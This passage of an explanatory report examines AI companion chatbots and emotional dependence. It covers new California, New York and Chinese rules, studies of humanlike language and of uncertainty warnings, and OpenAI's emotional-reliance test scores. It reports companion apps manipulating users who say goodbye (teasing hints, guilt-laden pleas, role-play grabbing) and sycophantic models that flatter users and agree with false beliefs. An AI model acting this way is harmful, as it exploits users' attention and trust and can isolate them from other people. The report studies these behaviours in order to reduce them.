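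A three-hour reminder will reach people in unusually long sessions, who may be at higher risk, but it will miss a habit that builds up through short daily conversations. In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest users averaged about 28 minutes a day, so few participants can have talked long enough to trigger one. If Ruth talks to Milo for 45 minutes every evening for a year, she will never see the reminder.

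California's second law, SB 1119, replaces the three-hour reminder for minors with much stricter time limits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that supporters named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI backed it. The law sets the time limits by default and turns off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and only a parent can change these settings (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

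A daily time limit is more promising than a notice because it doesn't depend on persuading the child of anything. The most relevant experiment offers only indirect support. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely without AI, but they tested adults who stopped altogether, with software that blocked many services at once. California's daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who runs out of time on one app can open another. The experiment also gives no reason to prefer two hours to one or three, since heavier users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did.

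Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties begin on July 1. The repeal of the old reminder is not delayed, so for six months California appears to require neither the three-hour reminder for minors nor the rules that replace it.

**Claims to be human or to feel.** Both of the newer laws go beyond notices and restrict what a chatbot may write to a child. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) also covers suggestions that it has a personal relationship with the user. These rules address the weakness in Kleinert and colleagues' label, because a child would no longer be told that a chatbot is a machine and then read about its feelings. They are harder to apply than a timer. Justine Gluck of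 the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear how to tell ordinary conversation from banned behaviour (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

China's rules cover adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins reports that five government agencies issued the Interim Measures on humanlike interactive AI on April 10, 2026. The measures took effect on July 15 and cover services that simulate a person's personality. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. An earlier draft would have required companies to tell users that they were talking to an AI and to alert them after two hours of continuous use, according to Rahmat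 Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* adds that emotional companions would have had to make it easy for users to leave. The final rules may differ from the draft. A two-hour alert would have the same drawback as New York's three-hour one. An easy exit would at least help people who have already decided to leave.

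An article in Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age. Research gives this some support, since most surveys that link anthropomorphism with dependence, including the one of 666 companion users in China, sampled adults. Ruth would get a daily notice in New York, but in California she would get one only if Milo could be mistaken for a human or its maker applied the rules for minors to every user.

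**Education and testing.** SB 1119 requires companies to promote their parental controls through reminders and tutorials, which teach parents how to use the settings, not how a chatbot works. From 2028, companies must also test their safety features on children and parents, but only to check that people can find and use them. A time limit could pass this test without making teenagers less dependent on the chatbot.

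The law's audits could provide more evidence, because the auditor's report must document how the company tested whether its safeguards work. The first reports are due by January 1, 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with revenue below $500 million, including many smaller makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Companies only have to publish a high-level summary of the report. The attorney general can obtain the full version but must keep it confidential.

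## Which model behaviours reduce the risk?

Besides adding a notice that explains what a chatbot is, developers can change what it writes. They can train the model to stop claiming feelings, to admit when it may be wrong, to disagree with users, to encourage them to see their friends, or to let them leave when they say goodbye.

The evidence for these changes is uneven. In experiments, people kept talking when chatbots pressured them to stay after they said goodbye, and flattery made people more willing to return, so there are good grounds for removing both. For several of the other changes, researchers have shown that the chatbot's wording changes but have not shown that users become less dependent.

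### Removing claims of feelings and experience

When Milo says "I missed you today", it claims to have had a feeling and to have spent the day waiting. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) catalogues this kind of language, drawing on 395 real cases in which someone had identified a system's output as humanlike or harmful. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), participants edited text to make it less humanlike. Their cuts included expressions of empathy, claims of physical experiences and references to a remembered past.

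To remove such language in training, developers need a way to measure it. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) uses GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said". The score is the logarithm of that ratio, so 0 means that a person and a thing are equally likely speakers, and 0.69 means that a person is about twice as likely. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it.

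They then collected 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less humanlike one, and trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to favour such replies. The new model's writing was significantly less humanlike. It scored higher overall on a standard benchmark but worse on the part that tests ordinary chat. The higher score doesn't show that the model became more capable. In one set of maths questions, 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones contained the word "I", so a model could gain marks just by avoiding that word.

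Users didn't seem to mind the model being less humanlike. On 500 prompts where the two models' replies clearly differed in tone, people preferred the less humanlike model 40% of the time and the original 36%, not a significant difference. One person wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". Others preferred the original because it was friendly and personable.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether readers of the plainer text saw less of a mind in the model or relied on it less. They infer a risk from the high correlation (0.87) between humanlike tone and social closeness, which other researchers have linked to emotional dependence. But GPT-2 produced both scores. The closeness score came from comparing phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". The correlation is between two properties of the text, so it can't show how the text affects readers.

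In an earlier experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues lowered anthropomorphism by telling Gemini to show fewer humanlike behaviours. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people became less attached to chatbots that avoided relationship-building. Both experiments changed many behaviours at once, so they don't show how much Ruth would benefit if Milo stopped claiming to miss her but stayed just as warm. There is less reason to expect that making chatbots less humanlike would affect over-reliance, since people in the investment game didn't trust a humanlike chatbot with more money.

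### Admitting uncertainty

Over-reliance calls for a different remedy, which is for the model to tell users when an answer is uncertain. Ruth posted her letter to the landlord without looking up the law it cited, and she might have checked if Milo had written that the rule varies from city to city. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically fail to convey how uncertain their answers are, which can lead people to over-rely on wrong ones.

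According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarises controlled studies, expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model. But people are better off only if these warnings appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and attaches a warning to 30. If 15 of the wrong answers carry a warning, a user who checks only those 30 will catch 15 mistakes. If the chatbot attaches its warnings at random, the same amount of checking will catch about six.

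Warnings can also put people off good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of helping people rely on a model appropriately. Those based on uncertainty could make the model seem less accurate and less useful in general, and people then became more averse to all its advice instead of more selective. Only a disclaimer about reliance kept people's confidence in line with their decisions. With the disclaimer, using the model's advice raised their confidence less when they over-relied on it than when they were right to rely on it. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating.

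A developer must also decide whether the model should write "I'm not sure" or something impersonal, such as "sources disagree about this". The first-person version is a humanlike cue, so a safeguard against over-reliance could make a chatbot seem slightly more like a person. Among replies to a question about the capital of Malawi, Cheng and colleagues class "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" as low in humanlike tone, "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" as higher, and a reply that opens with "Happy to help!" and continues "I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe" as extreme.

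The word "I" probably does little to make a chatbot seem humanlike, since it had no overall effect in the voice experiment by Cohn and colleagues. It makes more sense to choose wording by how many mistakes it leads people to catch than by whether it uses "I". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) comes close to measuring this by recording whether people follow the model's links or search the web for themselves.

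*Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the sources barely support the claim. A citation that Ruth never opens could leave her more confident in a bad letter.

### Warmth, errors and flattery

Making a model warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained for warmth made more errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

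The errors are surprising because the researchers' instructions for rewriting replies required every fact to stay unchanged. The instructions defined warmth as empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend. The models were therefore not simply copying mistakes deliberately put into the examples. One possible explanation is that people often avoid correcting someone they are comforting, and a model that learns to sound comforting may learn this habit too. If a grieving man writes that vitamins would have saved his father, for example, the model may endorse his claim while validating his grief.

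These errors could add to another effect of warmth. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more readily with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one, even though both were wrong equally often. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a neutral chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users accept half of those mistakes, or five. If warmth raised the errors to 15 and the acceptance rate to 67%, users would accept about ten, so two modest effects could together double the harm.

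A chatbot's agreement can do harm even when the question has no factual answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), another team led by Myra Cheng studied advice about conflicts between people. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants who got sycophantic advice became less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its responses more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

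The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than these measures support. Someone can plan to return to a chatbot just because it is useful, which isn't dependence in Yan's stricter sense. The drop in willingness to make peace is more worrying. If Milo keeps telling Ruth that her brother was unreasonable, she may lose one of the few people who could make her less reliant on Milo.

These harms can occur even if the user doesn't see a mind in the chatbot. Ruth's brother thinks of Milo as a clever autocomplete. If he asks it about the quarrel and gets a well-written case for his side, he may become surer that he is right, as he might after reading a newspaper that shares his politics. He may even give the answer extra weight because he assumes a machine has no reason to flatter him. A wrong drug dose is just as dangerous to someone who thinks he is using a search engine. A company could remove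 Milo's name, voice and professed feelings without preventing these harms.

Reducing sycophancy has better support than most of the changes considered here, because the experiments compared sycophantic models with less sycophantic ones and measured the effect on people's intentions. But it is commercially unattractive, because participants preferred the model that made them less willing to make peace. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them sycophantic again.

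### Letting people leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A farewell gives the company a last chance to keep the user, and many companies have a reason to take it. Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and purchases. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) reports that Microsoft judges its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of turns in a session.

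To test how six apps respond when a user says goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was highest for PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%), followed by Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Since the manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, they evidently don't depend on an established relationship with the user.

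The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
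| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go, in role play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Remark that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a polite farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but this makes the effect sound larger than it is, because hardly anyone wrote anything after a polite farewell. The most effective tactic added about 82 seconds. If it worked equally well on Ruth every night for a year, she would spend a little over eight extra hours chatting. The effect might also fade once she learned that the chatbot's "one more thing" wasn't very interesting.

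The plea that Jessie needed the user came closest to claiming that Jessie had a mind that could be hurt, and it was the least effective of the five tactics. Ratings collected afterwards suggest that people stayed out of curiosity after the hint of something to come, and that anger led them to send more messages after the other tactics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. A similar hint at the end of a chapter would keep someone reading, so its effect may not depend on believing that the chatbot has a mind.

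Guilt may matter more in a real relationship. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the researchers note that guilt usually arises between people who are already close. Even so, among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 43% were polite, and some of them reassured the chatbot, while 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. As in the old experiments on politeness to computers, their politeness doesn't show that they thought the chatbot had feelings.

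Direct experimental evidence supports using a plain goodbye from the chatbot to let people stop when they want to, and this takes nothing useful away from them. A single session can't show whether it also makes them less dependent over months.

Companies may drop some of these tactics without being required to. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others, and needy or coercive language provoked the worst reactions. Companies therefore have a reason to drop that language, but less reason to drop farewells that appeal to curiosity, which kept people on the app the longest. A rule that covered only guilt and threats would miss this most effective tactic.

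### Setting boundaries, and how OpenAI tests for them

A model can also avoid encouraging users to rely on it above other people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, with users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive relationships or ones that foster dependency. For users it takes to be under 18, OpenAI also trains the model to avoid romantic role play and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need more support, the model should encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people. If Ruth wrote that Milo was the only one she could talk to, a companion app might promise never to leave her, but a model following these rules might ask who else knew about the eviction.

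Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that restraint of this kind can limit attachment, but it didn't isolate the effect of pointing users to other people. That advice also depends on the user having someone to call.

OpenAI has published the most detailed results on whether its models keep to such rules. In 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes changes to the model made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It also introduced a test for "emotional reliance", which a model passes if it produces no content that OpenAI's own policies prohibit as related to unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The test became a regular part of OpenAI's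 pre-release safety review with the *GPT-5.1 System Card*.

The 2026 version uses long conversations with a simulated user who tries to get the model to break the policy. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these results.

| Model | Messages that complied with the emotional-reliance policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% |
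| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

The scores have not risen steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol put into ChatGPT in August scored 96.1%, down from 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable and saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model on real users. On a separate set of difficult cases involving under-18s, the new model scored 92.1%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both kinds of test.

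A model that complies with the policy in nearly every reply can still violate it in many conversations. If each reply had an independent 95.3% chance of complying, about 62% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. At 98.5%, about 26% would. Real violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also built the test from cases that its models handled badly. The scores therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT breaks the policy in ordinary use.

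The scores also depend heavily on who writes the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares a new voice model with its predecessor. On artificial prompts that OpenAI generated from its policies, the new model scored 91% for emotional reliance, up from its predecessor's 72%. On prompts from real users, the score fell from 88% to 82%, but the change was not statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real users' conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users persistently steer the model towards unsafe replies. Someone like Ruth would talk to a companion under the same conditions.

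Language models grade the replies, as OpenAI stated when it introduced the test. They can grade far more conversations than clinicians could, but a grader that uses the same standard for a caring reply as the model it is grading may miss the same problems. OpenAI also writes the policy, builds the test and publishes the result. Even a perfect score would show only that the model's replies followed OpenAI's policy. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether they became less dependent.

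### The case for keeping some warmth

Most participants in the ten-country study said they wanted chatbots to be more like a person. But in more than 400,000 examples from existing datasets, Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the less humanlike of two replies.

The two findings can be reconciled. Most of the datasets record choices between answers, often to requests for information or help with a task, where a friendly preamble gets in the way. The preference for less humanlike replies was also slight, with the favoured replies at most about 4% less humanlike in any dataset. For greetings, people if anything leaned towards the more humanlike reply. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which people favoured more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support, so a user who dislikes a friendly preamble to a block of code may still want some kindness after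 a bereavement.

Drawing on 50 years of research into human relationships, Smith and colleagues conclude that people can experience chatbots' responses as supportive, which can help them feel connected and give them opportunities to grow. But they also argue that even a very warm chatbot asks almost nothing of its users, who therefore miss the benefits of compromising and making sacrifices for someone else. Such a chatbot may also, in their view, reinforce users' bad habits. A chatbot that says "I need you" imitates a person's need, but the user has no one to help.

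A cold chatbot has its own risks. Suppose a man writes that he can't see the point of going on, and the chatbot replies that it is a language model and has no feelings about his situation. The reply is accurate and avoids any hint of a relationship, but he may take it as another rejection and close the app before he reads the crisis line number. Even in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which didn't require participants to be in distress, users of the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse about it after saying goodbye.

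Developers can aim for something between that reply and "I missed you". A chatbot can recognise that someone is exhausted without claiming to be sad about it, and it can be kind to Ruth while telling her that her brother may have a point. The contrast in the MIT trial between recognising a user's emotions and sharing them gives slight support to this approach. Training a model to write this way may be difficult, because training for warmth led to more errors and more agreement with users even when the researchers asked for every fact to stay the same.
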